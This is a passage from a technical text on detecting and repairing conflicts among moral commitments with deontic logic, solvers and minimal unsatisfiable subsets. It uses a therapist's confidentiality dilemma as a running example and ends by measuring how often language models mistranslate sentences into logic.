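In every version of the therapist's example so far, C1 (keep confidences) and C2 (warn people in danger) conflict only because of B1, the claim that warning the woman requires disclosing what the patient said. Without B1, the therapist could fulfil both duties, for instance by telling her to stay with her sister for a week but not telling her why. Anyone who thinks that would be an adequate warning should reject B1.

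Most conflicts between moral principles depend on facts, since people rarely accept two principles that directly deny each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* begins with an example from Plato, in which Socrates attacks the rule that one should repay one's debts by imagining a man who borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. The rule conflicts with the duty to protect people from harm only because the friend is now dangerous.

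Bridge premises are factual claims about what acts involve, cause or exclude. In the table, □ again means "in every course of events still open to the people involved".

| Relation | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Involves | Warning her involves disclosing what he said. | □(w → d) |
| Causes | Warning her will make the patient give up treatment. | □(w → e) |
| Excludes | The therapist cannot sit with two patients in different hospitals tonight. | □¬(a ∧ b) |

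In standard deontic logic (SDL), a causal bridge can turn a side effect into a duty. O w and □(w → e) entail O e, "it ought to be that the patient gives up treatment". The therapist does not believe this and regards the lost treatment as a bad side effect. If the therapist also thinks the patient ought to stay in treatment, the solver will report a contradiction, which is useful because no available course of action achieves both aims. A pipeline can therefore use causal bridges to look for conflicts, but it should not list the side effects as duties.

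### Marcus's definition of consistency

Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) that a dilemma doesn't show that a moral code is inconsistent. On her definition, rules are consistent "if there are possible circumstances in which no conflict will emerge". McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, points out that this mirrors the usual definition of consistency for sentences. Greenspan (1983) illustrates Marcus's view with a doctor who can save only one of two patients, much like the earlier case of the twins. The doctor's code is consistent because a doctor could obey it in a world where emergencies never coincide, and C1 and C2 are consistent by the same test.

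McConnell accepts the definition but thinks it leaves out what people want from a moral code. A criminal defence lawyer has a duty to keep a client's secrets and a duty to be candid with the court, which includes reporting the client's perjury. These duties never conflict in a world where clients don't commit perjury, but that doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied under oath. McConnell calls the missing feature *harmony*, which means that a code never requires incompatible acts.

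Read literally, Marcus's definition is also very easy to satisfy. A code that says "keep secret whatever a patient tells you in confidence" and "reveal whatever a patient tells you in confidence" meets it, because therapists could obey both rules in a world where patients confide nothing. As before, s stands for "he told me in confidence" and g for "she is in serious danger". A solver would also find the two rules consistent, since s → ¬d and s → d are both true when s is false. As with the care robot's rules, the pipeline can detect the conflict only by adding a situation in which the rules apply. The table uses formulas without O.

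| What the solver receives | C1 and C2 (s → ¬d, g → w) | Keep and reveal (s → ¬d, s → d) |
|---|---|---|
| The rules alone | Consistent | Consistent |
| The rules, s and g | Consistent | Contradictory |
| The rules, s, g and w → d | Contradictory | Contradictory |

The middle row distinguishes a code that contradicts itself whenever it applies from one that does so only in certain circumstances. Only the code in the right-hand column needs revision whatever the facts are.

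A checker that counted every conflict under the actual facts as a defect would favour codes that require little. A code that required only silence and celibacy would rarely produce conflicts, as McConnell notes, but it would omit most of what people owe each other. Marcus concluded instead that people ought to arrange their lives so that conflicts seldom arise. A therapist who tells every new patient that threats against other people are not confidential has limited the promise in advance, so C1 and C2 need not conflict.

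Some conflicts also involve more than one person. In McConnell's example, Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter the same doll, and the only shop that sells it has one left. If p is "Sally buys the doll" and q is "Frank buys the doll", then O p, O q and □¬(p ∧ q) are contradictory in SDL, because O doesn't record whose duty it is. But each parent can keep the promise if the other doesn't buy the doll first. McConnell argues that the rule for combining duties applies only to the duties of one agent, since nobody can choose an act that two people perform between them. The pipeline should therefore record who has each duty and combine only duties of the same person.

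### How strong the bridge has to be

B1 has the form □(w → d) in earlier sections because the plain conditional w → d is too weak. The following model, with one actual world and one ideal world, proves that O ¬d, O w and w → d are consistent in SDL.

| World | w | d | w → d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | false | false | true |
| Ideal | true | false | false |

In the ideal world the therapist warns her (w) and discloses nothing (¬d), so O w and O ¬d are true in the actual world. The conditional w → d is also true there, but only because the therapist does not warn her, which makes w → ¬d true as well. As long as the therapist does not warn her, w → d holds whether or not the therapist could warn her without disclosing anything.

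Replacing w → d with □(w → d) brings back the SDL contradiction from an earlier section, because the conditional must then hold in the ideal world too.

This result assumes that every ideal world is one of the worlds □ covers. Whether that is plausible depends on the kind of necessity □ expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that □ usually stands for logical necessity in this kind of principle, and reads it as physical necessity to connect it with what a person cannot do. If □ means logical necessity, B1 is false, because no law of logic prevents a discreet warning. If □ covers only the worlds the therapist can still bring about, B1 may be true, but the ideal worlds may not be among them.

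Suppose that yesterday the woman would have listened to a warning without a reason, but today she will listen only if she hears what the patient said. In the ideal world, the therapist warned her yesterday without disclosing what the patient said. That world is no longer possible. Two worlds are still open today, one in which the therapist stays silent and one in which the therapist warns her and discloses. O ¬d and O w are true because of what happens in the ideal world, and □(w → d) is true because it holds in both open worlds, so the three formulas are consistent again. The contradiction returns only if we assume that what ought to happen can still happen.

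### "Ought implies can"

That assumption is the principle that "ought" implies "can". Let ◇p mean that p happens in some course of events still open. The principle is then O p → ◇p, or equivalently ¬◇p → ¬O p. The second form connects facts to duties, so if the therapist cannot reach her, the therapist has no duty to reach her. The principle also restores the therapist's contradiction, by the argument against dilemmas from an earlier section. The two duties combine into O(¬d ∧ w), which now implies ◇(¬d ∧ w), and B1 rules that out.

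Anyone who uses standard deontic logic (SDL) and assumes that every ideal world is possible is committed to the principle that "ought" implies "can". If p is impossible, ¬p holds in every possible world and therefore in every ideal one, so O ¬p is true. Axiom D rules out O p and O ¬p both being true, so O p is false.

The main objection to the principle is that people could escape duties by making them impossible to fulfil. If the therapist burns the only note of the woman's address, the therapist can no longer warn her, and the principle implies that the duty to warn her no longer exists. The gambler who cannot repay his debt, from an earlier section, raises the same problem. Defenders of the principle can reply that duties hold at particular times. Yesterday the therapist had a duty to warn her, broke it by burning the note, and now has other duties, such as calling the police. This explains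 why the therapist is to blame, but it fits less well with how people talk, since "I ought to warn her, and now I can't" sounds like an honest admission rather than a contradiction.

Philosophers have also used dilemmas as counterexamples. According to the encyclopedia, E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg gave up "ought implies can" because of dilemmas, while Williams gave up the rule for combining duties. The encyclopedia adds that those who believe dilemmas exist need an independent reason to doubt the principle they reject, or the debate ends in a standoff. The burned note is such a reason because it involves no dilemma.

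Those who deny that dilemmas exist can treat "ought implies can" as a moral claim instead of a truth about the meaning of "ought". This is safer for a checker because the therapist can then reject the principle like any other commitment on the list, and the checker can report whether a conflict depends on it. For this to work, the logic must not assume that every ideal world is possible.

### Where bridge premises come from

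The speaker is the best source for a bridge premise, and their wording often indicates how strong the premise is. "I can't warn her without telling her what he said" supports □(w → d). "If I warn her, I'll tell her what he said" may only express an intention, and translating it with □ as well would then create a false conflict.

When the speaker leaves the bridge unstated, older logical methods search a knowledge base for it. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) describes how this works. To get from "the weather report predicts rain" to "you should take an umbrella", the program searches for a formula that connects the two, such as "if the report predicts rain, take an umbrella". These methods assume that the knowledge base already contains enough formulas. A general knowledge base might cover umbrellas, but it would not contain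 B1, which concerns one threat and one woman.

Language models can write the missing premise themselves, but this is risky because the same reason can support opposite conclusions, depending on which fact the model adds. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) uses readers' comments on *New York Times* debates to build a dataset around this observation. One comment argued that declawing cats should be illegal because cats need their claws for defence. The unstated premise is that most house cats face enemies. If most do not, the same reason fits the claim that declawing should be legal.

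Habernal and colleagues had crowd workers write premises that would make each reason support the opposite claim. The workers produced 5,342 premises, of which 3,791 were judged relevant to the reason. After further filtering, 1,970 test items remained, each with a reason, a claim and two candidate premises. People chose the right premise 79.8% of the time, and those with extensive training in reasoning did so 90.9% of the time. The best of the neural networks tested scored 56.0%, barely above chance, but it predates large language models, so its score doesn't show what current systems can do. The workers' premises are still evidence that, for many of the reasons, a writer who knows the desired conclusion can find a plausible fact that leads to it.

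Feng and Hunter used this dataset and a second one about everyday events. They gave DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim, and it wrote one to three intermediate steps between them. The same kind of parser and solver as in their study described in an earlier section then tested whether the claim followed. The table gives the percentage of 250 items from each dataset for which the solver found the expected entailment.

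| Added premises | Everyday events | Debate comments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 27.6 |
| The dataset's own premise | 52.0 | 29.2 |
| One step from the model | 62.4 | 48.0 |
| Two steps from the model | 66.0 | 49.6 |
| Three steps from the model | 71.6 | 56.0 |

The human-written and human-checked premise from the debate dataset raised the score by only 1.6 points, while a single model-generated step raised it by 20.4. The model's sentences may simply have been easier for the parser to match with the claim. The correct answer to every item in this comparison was "entailment", so the scores include no penalty for proving claims that don't follow.

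The matching step also adds connecting premises. If two phrases are similar enough in meaning, the program gives them the same letter, so "the tiger is walking" and "the tiger is moving" become one statement. If a classifier judges two phrases contradictory, as with "walking" and "sleeping", the program writes one as the negation of the other. This is stronger than saying that they exclude each other, because it implies that a tiger that isn't walking must be sleeping, when it could be awake and sitting still.

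The difference matters for duties. "The therapist tells the woman" (a) and "the therapist tells nobody" (b) can't both be true, but both are false if the therapist tells only the police. Someone who thinks the therapist ought to do neither accepts O ¬a and O ¬b, which are consistent with □¬(a ∧ b). If the program writes b as ¬a, the duties become O ¬a and O ¬¬a, which contradict each other in SDL.

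Feng and Hunter also counted conflicts separately in that earlier study of short argumentative texts. As the model added more steps, the share of conflicts the solver could prove rose from 31% to 52%, but only about half of the conflicts the pipeline reported were real. The model wrote no premises for unrelated pairs, yet the pipeline still classified 37% of them as supporting or conflicting with each other. A checker with these error rates would miss many of the therapist's conflicts and report others that do not exist.

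People don't agree on missing premises either. Pastor and Oostdijk report that when Boltužić and Šnajder (2016) let annotators write such premises freely, the annotators' versions shared only 32% of their words. This figure overstates the disagreement, because two differently worded premises can mean the same thing. Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, avoided the problem by deleting sentences from learners' essays, which gave them 17,762 gaps with a known answer. But the writers had chosen to include those sentences, so restoring them is weak practice for finding what speakers leave out.

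Showing the bridge to the person improves accuracy and can also prompt them to question it. Pastor and Oostdijk describe a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006, which found that voters mostly let contestable claims pass when slogans only implied them, but resisted the same claims when pilot versions stated them openly. A therapist may likewise assume B1 without examining it until it appears on a screen as "there is no way to warn her without disclosing what he said".

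How a pipeline asks for connecting facts also matters. If the goal were to prove a contradiction, a refinement loop like that of Farjami and colleagues would lead the model to look for facts that make the commitments conflict. It is better to ask "Could the therapist warn her without disclosing what he said?" before running the solver, and to have the therapist confirm the answer.

### Bridges that may be false

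A pipeline should store each bridging premise with a label showing how far the person accepts it. Three labels are enough for the therapist's case.

| Mark | Example | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|---|
| True | The patient spoke in confidence. | Includes it in every run |
| Likely | Warning her requires disclosing what he said. | Attaches a probability to any conflict that needs it |
| Disputed | Staying silent when she asks about him is lying. | Runs the solver with and without it, and reports both verdicts |

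The disputed premise would connect C1 with C4, the rule against lying. It looks like a factual claim, but its truth depends on what counts as a lie. Assigning it a probability would obscure the fact that the disagreement is about a concept.

When the bridge premises are likely but not certain, the probability of a conflict is the total probability of the combinations of facts under which the solver finds a contradiction. Suppose that B1 and B2 are independent, and that the therapist is 90% sure of B1 and 60% sure of B2, the claim that the law requires the disclosure.

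| B1 | B2 | Probability | Verdict on C1 to C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.54 | C1 conflicts with C2 and C3 |
| true | false | 0.36 | C1 conflicts with C2 |
| false | true | 0.06 | C1 conflicts with C3 |
| false | false | 0.04 | Consistent |

The probability that C1 conflicts with something is 0.96, which is higher than the probability of either bridge alone. With n uncertain bridges, a full check covers up to 2ⁿ combinations.

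A conflict that needs several bridges is no more likely than the least likely of them. Suppose B1 rests on two claims: the woman will take the warning seriously only if she learns who made the threat (probability 0.8), and naming him reveals what he said (0.9). If the claims are independent, both hold with probability 0.72. Without that assumption, the probability can be anywhere from 0.7 (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) to 0.8. If the pipeline has no information about how its bridges are related, it should report the range.

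These calculations apply when the therapist doesn't know whether a discreet warning is possible, not when one is possible but usually fails, for instance because nine out of ten women guess where the warning came from. In that case □(w → d) is false, and C1 and C2 are consistent in SDL. The therapist still faces the hard decision of how much risk to a patient's secret the duty to warn can justify, which a consistency check cannot settle.

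## Finding the smallest conflict and repairing it

The verdict "unsatisfiable" applies to a whole list of formulas, but a therapist also needs to know which commitments conflict and which changes would remove the conflict. Six formulas can be analyzed by hand, as in the first section, while a list of fifty commitments and bridge premises needs a program.

### The smallest conflicts and the smallest repairs

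A *minimal unsatisfiable subset* (MUS) is an inconsistent set of formulas that becomes consistent if we remove any one member. A *minimal correction set* (MCS) is a set of formulas whose removal makes the rest of the list consistent, although removing only some of them would not. Two MCSes of the same list can differ in size, because "minimal" means only that every member is needed.

The therapist's formulas are ¬d (C1), w (C2), l (C3), ¬x (C4), w → d (B1) and l → d (B2). They have two MUSes and five MCSes.

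| Kind | Members | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| MUS | C1, C2, B1 | The therapist cannot keep the secret and warn her if warning requires disclosure. |
| MUS | C1, C3, B2 | The therapist cannot keep the secret and obey the law if the law requires disclosure. |
| MCS | C1 | Give up confidentiality. |
| MCS | C2, C3 | Give up the duty to warn and the duty to obey the law. |
| MCS | C2, B2 | Give up the duty to warn and deny that the law requires disclosure. |
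| MCS | C3, B1 | Give up the duty to obey the law and deny that warning requires disclosure. |
| MCS | B1, B2 | Deny both facts. |

C4, the rule against lying, is not part of any conflict or repair. The table stays the same in standard deontic logic (SDL) if each commitment is prefixed with the obligation operator O and each bridge with the necessity operator □, because unconditional duties are consistent in SDL exactly when their contents are consistent with each other.

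A repair must remove at least one formula from every MUS, because any MUS left intact would keep the remaining formulas inconsistent. Removing at least one from each is also enough, because every inconsistent list contains a MUS. So the MCSes are exactly the minimal sets that share a member with every MUS, called minimal *hitting sets*. In the example, C1 belongs to both MUSes, so removing it alone is a repair. Someone who keeps C1 has to remove C2 or B1 from one MUS and C3 or B2 from the other, which gives the four pairs.

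The repairs also determine the conflicts. Removing an MCS leaves a *maximal consistent subset*, a consistent set that becomes inconsistent if we add any other formula from the list. A set of formulas from the list is inconsistent exactly when none of these subsets contains it, which means that it contains a formula from every MCS. The MUSes are therefore the minimal sets that contain a formula from every MCS.

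Researchers have found this relationship several times. According to *Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012), the earliest known statement of it comes from Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems, where a MUS is called a "minimal conflict set" and an MCS a "minimal diagnosis". In *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints* (2008), Liffiton and Sakallah used the relationship to build a program that finds all the MUSes of a list.

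### Finding one conflict by deletion

The simplest way to find a MUS is to remove the formulas one at a time and call the solver after each removal. If the remaining formulas are still inconsistent, the removed formula was unnecessary and stays out. Otherwise, it goes back in. The table shows the algorithm applied to the therapist's list, which the solver has already found inconsistent.

| Call | Removed | Formulas tested | Solver's result | Decision |
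|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C1 | C2, C3, C4, B1, B2 | Consistent | Put C1 back |
| 2 | C2 | C1, C3, C4, B1, B2 | Inconsistent | Leave C2 out |
| 3 | C3 | C1, C4, B1, B2 | Consistent | Put C3 back |
| 4 | C4 | C1, C3, B1, B2 | Inconsistent | Leave C4 out |
| 5 | B1 | C1, C3, B2 | Inconsistent | Leave B1 out |
| 6 | B2 | C1, C3 | Consistent | Put B2 back |

The result is {C1, C3, B2}, the conflict between confidentiality and the law. One pass is enough because if removing C1 makes a set consistent, removing it from any subset of that set will too, so the algorithm never has to test C1 again.

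The algorithm missed the conflict about warning because it tried C2 before C3. If it had tried C3 first, it would have returned {C1, C2, B1}. A pipeline can therefore influence which conflict it reports by first trying the formulas that are less important to include. If the therapist cares more about moral conflicts than legal ones, the pipeline can try C3 and B2 first, and they will appear in the result only if every conflict involves the law.

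A therapist who sees only one MUS may resolve it and believe the list is now consistent. Liffiton and Sakallah compare this to explaining a leaky sieve by pointing at a single hole. If the therapist receives {C1, C3, B2} and decides that breaking the law is acceptable here, C1, C2 and B1 still conflict.

### Finding every conflict

*Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes a common way to find the rest. The program picks a subset of the list whose consistency the earlier results do not settle. If the subset is inconsistent, the program shrinks it to a MUS, as in the trace above. If it is consistent, the program adds formulas for as long as it stays consistent, which yields a maximal consistent subset. Each of the 64 subsets of the six formulas either contains one of the two MUSes or lies inside one of the five maximal consistent subsets, so the program can stop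 after finding these seven sets.

Liffiton and Sakallah's program, CAMUS, finds all the repairs first and derives the conflicts from them. It gives every formula a switch, so that C1 becomes y₁ → ¬d, and setting y₁ to false turns C1 off. The solver then looks for ways to make the list consistent with at most one formula off, then at most two, and so on:

1. With at most one formula off, the solver finds {C1}. The program adds the requirement that C1 stay on.
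2. With at most two off, the solver finds the four pairs. After each one, the program adds the requirement that at least one member of that pair stay on.
3. No way of making the list consistent now remains, whatever the limit, so the program has found every MCS.
4. The program computes the minimal sets that meet all five, which are {C1, C2, B1} and {C1, C3, B2}.

This indirect method saves work because, in practice, it is easier to find a consistent subset than an inconsistent one directly. But the program has to finish the first phase. If it stopped after finding {C1} and {C2, C3}, it might report {C1, C2} as a conflict because that set contains a member of each, even though C1 and C2 are consistent without B1.

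In the worst case there are too many results to list, and no method can avoid this. Liffiton and Sakallah point out that n separate conflicts with k formulas each produce kⁿ minimal repairs, so a person with ten unrelated three-formula dilemmas would have 59,049 repairs to choose from. There can also be too many conflicts to list. If the therapist has promised appointments to twenty patients this afternoon but has time for only nine, any ten of the promises conflict with the fact about time, which gives 184,756 MUSes. The user doesn't need that list, because one sentence about the shortage of time explains all of them. A pipeline should limit the number of results and tell the user when it reaches the limit.

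### What solvers return instead

Most solvers can identify a set of formulas responsible for a contradiction, called an *unsatisfiable core*. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) defines a core as any unsatisfiable set of clauses taken from the list, so every MUS is a core, but some cores are not minimal. The therapist's whole list is a core, even though C4 has nothing to do with the conflict. Some writers, including Liffiton and Sakallah, use the two terms as synonyms.

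A core with unnecessary formulas can lead the therapist to blame the wrong principle. *Minimal unsatisfiable core extraction for SMT* (Guthmann, Strichman and Trostanetski, 2016) reported that Z3 and several similar solvers made no attempt to minimize their cores, and that no publicly available SMT solver guaranteed a minimal one. Solvers change, so anyone building a pipeline should check how its solver behaves, or run the deletion algorithm on the core, which takes only one solver call per formula in the core.

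Z3 also lets the pipeline decide which formulas can appear in a core. As Bjørner (2025), in *Programming Z3*, explains, a core contains only formulas that the user has asked Z3 to track. The following Python program tracks the commitments but not the bridges:

```
from z3 import *
d, w, l, x = Bools("d w l x")
s = Solver()
s.add(Implies(w, d), Implies(l, d))      # B1 and B2, untracked
s.assert_and_track(Not(d), "C1")
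s.assert_and_track(w, "C2")
s.assert_and_track(l, "C3")
s.assert_and_track(Not(x), "C4")
print(s.check(), s.unsat_core())
```

The minimal conflicts are now {C1, C2} and {C1, C3}. This suits a therapist who is certain of the facts and wants to know which principles clash because of them. If the therapist doubts B1, the pipeline should also track it, so that it appears in the report and the therapist can question it.

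A conflict report should list the therapist's own sentences, so each sentence should count as one item even when its translation has several parts. For example, "keep confidences unless she is in serious danger, in which case warn her" becomes two conditionals. Liffiton and Sakallah's program can treat these parts as a group. The therapist can then closely reread the few sentences in a minimal unsatisfiable subset and check whether any of them was mistranslated.

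### Tracing a conflict back to a legal provision

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) uses cores to check official notices. When a California county stops someone's CalFresh food assistance, it must send a notice that explains why. The paper's system tests whether the explanation fits the regulations.

OpenAI's o1 language model translates each provision into a formula, which the system stores with a citation. The model also translates the explanation in the notice, and the system adds the facts of the case from the record of an appeal hearing. An SMT solver then checks everything together. If the result is "unsatisfiable", the system looks up the citations of the provisions in the unsatisfiable core, a set of formulas that can't all be true together. This result means that the explanation doesn't justify the decision,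 which may still be right for another reason.

In one case, a county ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. His income was $2,678.41 a month, and the highest limit that could apply was $2,082. The formulas were consistent. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed only the decision, to "eligible", the solver found a contradiction, and the core contained the provision on the income limit.

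Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla repeated this with 50 cases, ten for each of five topics, and tested each with both the real decision and its opposite. The solver's verdict was right about 98% of the time. Identifying the responsible provision was harder, with F1 scores (which drop for missing or extra answers) from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Each case depended on a single provision, so a core that contained the right provision and two others would score 0.5. They describe their cores as minimal but mention no step that minimizes them, so extra provisions may have lowered the scores.

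In the income case, the county's explanation and the regulation became the same formula, "if income exceeds the limit, the applicant is not eligible". The opposite decision therefore conflicts with each of them separately, which gives two MUSes, one of which contains no regulation. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that a contradiction can have several cores and that their core does not identify the one law that was broken. The test is also easier than real disputes, because reversing a decision directly contradicts a single rule.

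Two systems from earlier sections do something equivalent for moral texts, though neither works on a person's own list of commitments. When the situation is held fixed, the three checks that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran on dilemmas from novels amount to the definition of a two-member MUS. Ryu and colleagues' engine finds the minimal sets of premises that prove an argument's conclusion. If the premises are consistent, adding the negated conclusion to such a set produces a MUS.

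### Choosing a repair

The therapist's list has five minimal repairs. *Maximum satisfiability* (MaxSAT) is the standard way for a program to choose among them. It finds an assignment that makes as many formulas true as possible, which is the same as finding the smallest MCS. For the therapist this is {C1}, so a MaxSAT solver will select the repair that gives up confidentiality.

The solver recommends removing C1 because it belongs to both conflicts, so removing that one formula repairs them both, while every other repair removes two. The recommendation doesn't depend on how much confidentiality matters. Suppose the therapist had listed confidentiality three times, as a moral principle, as a promise to this patient and as a clause in a professional code, and all three became ¬d. Giving up confidentiality would then mean removing three formulas, so the solver would recommend removing one of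 the pairs instead, even though the therapist's convictions were the same.

Weighted MaxSAT gives each formula a weight and looks for the repair that drops the least total weight. The table shows the total weight each repair drops under four settings. A dash marks a repair that is ruled out in that setting because it denies a fact the therapist holds fixed.

| Repair | Every weight 1 | C1 weighs 3, the rest 1 | The same, with both bridges fixed | C1 weighs 3, C2 4, C3 1, B1 1, with B2 fixed |
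|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C2, C3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| C2, B2 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| C3, B1 | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| B1, B2 | 2 | 2 | – | – |
| Cheapest | C1 | Any pair | C2, C3 | C3, B1 |

In the second setting, four repairs tie, and the solver may return any of them. One is to deny both facts, which has no more total weight than giving up two duties. Holding the bridges fixed removes the tie, and the therapist then keeps the secret, gives no warning, and breaks the law. In the last setting, the duty to warn has the most weight and B1 is doubtful. The repair with the lowest total weight is to find a discreet way to warn her and to break the law that requires disclosure.

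The therapist should be cautious about that last answer, because it comes from adding weights that measure different things. The weight of C2 represents how much the duty to warn matters, and the weight of B1 represents how sure the therapist is that a discreet warning is impossible. Adding them lets a strong wish to keep both duties count as a reason to believe that a discreet warning will work. It is safer to hold the facts fixed, compute the repairs, and repeat this for each set of facts the therapist thinks possible.

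The therapist could also weaken a formula in an MCS instead of removing it. For example, she could replace ¬d with ¬d ∨ g, "the therapist does not disclose unless she is in serious danger". With g as a fact, the whole list is then consistent, and confidentiality still protects every patient who threatens nobody. A solver can confirm that the weaker formula removes the conflict, but not whether the therapist would accept the exception.

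### Repair in a model of reflective equilibrium

MaxSAT ignores how well the surviving commitments fit together, while reflective equilibrium treats this as a main reason for choosing one repair over another. The computer model by Beisbart and colleagues, introduced in the first section, makes the comparison exact by combining its three measures into one score:

score = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.1 × faithfulness

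Each of the three measures lies between 0 and 1, and the weights are those in their main examples. *Account* falls for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail, and by a smaller amount for each consequence of the theory that the agent does not accept. *Systematicity* is highest for a theory with a single principle. *Faithfulness* falls for each initial commitment that the agent drops or reverses.

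One of their examples has seven sentences. The sentence s₁ implies s₃, s₄, s₅ and ¬s₆, and s₂ implies s₅, s₆, s₇ and ¬s₄. The agent starts with s₂, s₃, s₄ and s₅, which are inconsistent because s₂ implies ¬s₄. The only MUS is {s₂, s₄}, so an equally weighted MaxSAT solver could drop either one. In the model, the agent can adopt s₁ or s₂ as the single principle and accept everything that follows from it. Working out the scores gives:

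| | Principle s₁ | Principle s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial commitments lost | s₂ | s₃ and s₄ |
| Account | 1 | 1 |
| Systematicity | 1 | 1 |
| Faithfulness | 1 − (1/7)² ≈ 0.980 | 1 − (2/7)² ≈ 0.918 |
| Score | 0.998 | 0.992 |

The model therefore drops s₂, since s₁ explains all three of the other commitments and s₂ explains only one. This is a better reason than MaxSAT can offer. But the model still decides by counting lost commitments, and it does not record that the agent may care more about some than about others. Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge this and say that weights for the commitments would be easy to add. They left them out to limit the number of adjustable settings.

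The model can also remove commitments that don't conflict with any others. In another example, the agent starts with s₃, s₄, s₅, ¬s₆ and s₇, which are consistent. The principle s₁ entails the first four but neither s₇ nor its negation. Keeping s₇ lowers account by 1/49 and dropping it lowers faithfulness by 1/49. Account has the larger weight, so the agent drops s₇. The therapist could lose C4 in the same way if no simple principle covered both honesty and the other commitments. Someone who thinks, as Ross did, that moral principles are irreducibly plural would regard this as a fault in the model. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the weights should be the same for everyone, vary with the topic, or be up to the individual.

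In the simulations, the agent adjusts the theory to the commitments, then the commitments to the theory, until nothing changes, rather than comparing all possible states at once. The runs ended in a state with the highest possible score 95% of the time from 500 random starting points and 88% of the time with 500 random choices of weights. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) continue this numerical testing in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*.

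Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, object that formal models of reflective equilibrium have so far handled only very simple sets of beliefs. This is partly because each adjustment of the commitments requires comparing every combination of accepting, rejecting or leaving open each sentence, and twenty sentences have about 3.5 billion combinations.

### Drawing consequences before the repair

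The therapist may need an answer before deciding which commitments to give up. Classical logic can't provide a useful one because an inconsistent list entails everything. If b stands for "the therapist burns down the clinic", the list yields d (from w and w → d), then d ∨ b, and then b, because ¬d rules out d. The same steps prove ¬b. A pipeline can avoid this by drawing consequences from the maximal consistent subsets, each of which is what remains after one minimal repair. The table shows what follows from each of the therapist's five subsets.

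| Conclusion | Without C1 | Without C2, C3 | Without C2, B2 | Without C3, B1 | Without B1, B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The therapist discloses | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The therapist does not disclose | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The therapist warns her | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The therapist does not lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The therapist burns down the clinic | No | No | No | No | No |

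A cautious pipeline accepts only what follows from all five subsets. Here that includes not lying but leaves disclosure and warning undecided. A permissive pipeline accepts whatever follows from at least one subset, so it returns both "discloses" and "does not disclose". It must not combine conclusions from different subsets, or the burning clinic will again be derivable. These options resemble Horty's two ways of deriving duties from defaults.

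Adopting whatever most of the subsets imply would be a mistake. Four of the five imply that the therapist does not disclose, but three of those four deny a fact, and MaxSAT recommended giving up confidentiality on the same list. With both bridges fixed, only the first two columns remain, and they disagree about everything except lying. Both still imply that the therapist either warns her, obeys the law and discloses, or does none of these things, which accurately describes the choice.

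The cautious answer also depends on how the pipeline divides the sentences. Suppose the therapist had written, "I ought to keep confidences and not lie", and the language model had translated this as the single formula ¬d ∧ ¬x. Any repair that gives up confidentiality would also remove the ban on lying, so "the therapist does not lie" would no longer follow from every subset. The pipeline should split such sentences before it draws consequences, even if it later groups the parts to report a conflict.

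If the list is long, computing every maximal consistent subset may take too long. A pipeline can instead reason only from formulas that belong to no MUS, because every minimal repair keeps them. This gives a smaller set of safe conclusions. If the pipeline has found only some of the MUSes, it has to label these conclusions provisional, because a formula that looks uninvolved may belong to an undiscovered conflict.

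## How often language models mistranslate

The repairs in the previous section depend on accurate formulas. If a language model mistranslates one sentence, the therapist might give up a principle to resolve a conflict it didn't cause. How often models mistranslate depends on the model, the sentences and the kind of error.

### Three kinds of error

A *syntax error* produces a formula that the solver cannot read. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) lists such errors as unmatched parentheses, unfinished formulas and variables that no quantifier covers.

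A *meaning error* produces a formula that parses but doesn't mean the same thing as the sentence, such as d → w for "warning her requires disclosure". According to *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), models misuse the formal language, claim more than the sentence does, cover only the common cases, or forget part of the sentence. Parsers and provers can't detect these errors by themselves because they are given only the formulas, not the English.

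A *symbol mismatch* occurs between formulas that are each correct on their own, like the earlier pair that used k for keeping the confidence and d for disclosing it. The solver reports an error only if the mismatch also breaks a syntax rule, for example if "warns" applies to one person in one formula and to two in another.

A formalization can give the expected verdict and still get the meaning wrong. Suppose the model reverses B2 and writes d → l instead of l → d. The therapist's list is still inconsistent, because C1, C2 and B1 conflict anyway, but the conflict with the law has disappeared. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studied errors of this kind in a test set of 950 model-written formalizations of 197 problems. Of these, 260 gave the same verdict as the reference formula without being equivalent to it. That share isn't a general error rate, because the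 set excluded formalizations that Z3 could not parse or decide.

### Measured rates

The best result comes from GAAR, the argument-reconstruction engine. Ryu and colleagues report that a human expert checked 209 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's translations into first-order logic and found 207 correct. Even at an error rate of 1% per sentence, a list of fifty sentences would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one wrong formula, if errors are independent.

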